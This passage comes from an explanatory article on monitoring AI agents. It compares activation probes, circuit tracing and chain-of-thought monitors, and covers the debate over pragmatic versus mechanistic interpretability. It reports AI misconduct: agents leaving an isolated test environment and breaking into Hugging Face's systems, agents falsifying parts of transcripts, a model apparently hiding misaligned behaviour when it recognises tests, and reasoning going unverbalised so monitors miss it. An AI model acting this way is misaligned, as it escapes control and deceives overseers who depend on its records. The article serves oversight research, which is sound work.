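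| Activations | Variables with a tested probe, whether or not the model writes about them | Variables without a probe, and whether the agent uses what the probe reads | Labels, access to the network and recalibration; little extra computation |
| Circuits | How the network computes and uses a variable in the cases studied | Other prompts, and computation that the tools can't explain | Researchers' time for each case |

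Activation probes need little computation because they reuse activations the network already computes. However, a shop that uses a model through an API usually can't read those activations, so the provider would have to run the probes.

Circuit tracing is too slow to run at every step. It is more useful for deciding where to place a probe before deployment and for investigating the cause of an alarm afterward.

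A chain-of-thought monitor doesn't require training a probe for each variable. If the refund agent writes "I'd better pay before this customer posts a review", a language model reading that text can recognise the problem even if no one had thought to check for threats.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's estimate of how its own tool would have performed.

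The written record was not fully reliable either. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Henry argues that the incident strengthens the case for reading activations, and notes that the reports don't mention anyone doing this. So the incident provides no evidence that an activation monitor would have worked.

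Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor that reads the text will miss more deviations, and an operator could mistake the drop in alarms for better behaviour.

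Training methods can make this worse. Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of written reasoning fragile and expects the field to move eventually towards models that reason in vectors instead of text. Before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now assesses how it would affect monitorability, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### How much mechanism a check needs

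Researchers disagree about whether such checks require a detailed account of how the network computes its decisions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why its team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Progress had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and judges them by whether they solve a measurable task.

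In the team's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector that represented this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. A partial understanding of the model was enough to repair the test.

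Google DeepMind had also expected probes on sparse features to hold up better in new settings than ordinary probes, but found that they mostly didn't. Tatsat and Shater's results on the new benchmark fit this, with ordinary probes doing better in three of four comparisons.

Google DeepMind describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several, to be judged by its results on practical tasks. In a companion post, the team says interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore prefers gathering evidence about a particular incident to trying to prove that a model is aligned. For the refund agent, this approach could support the claim that a threat led to one payment, but not that threats never influence payments.

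Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team had mainly been working towards a long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't verbalise and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, including descriptions at higher levels than individual components.

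Others argue that practical targets will crowd out understanding. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called understanding what models are thinking and how they operate "a task of overriding importance". In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that important scientific contributions often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". He suggests that Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. A third, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, considers the team's change of course entirely predictable.

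*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability methods carry extra overhead, yet researchers judge them against methods that don't look inside the model. It argues that the work that survives is then whatever wins the comparison, "not whatever produced understanding". The essay advises researchers to either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

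For a live check on V, the pragmatic side has the better argument. An operator can test a probe against the shop's records, measure its false alarms and swap activations to confirm that they matter, all without knowing how every layer computes V. Finding the circuit would take more work and produce the same alarm.

Operators have a stronger reason to study the mechanism in more detail when they want to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A probe could read the route that the Sokoban network had chosen, but researchers needed the circuit to find the rule behind the choice and predict when that rule would lead to a bad one. Similarly, a probe could read a refund agent's decisions accurately without revealing that the agent follows a slightly different rule from the one in the decision table. The difference might go unnoticed until a request arrives for which the two rules give different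 results.
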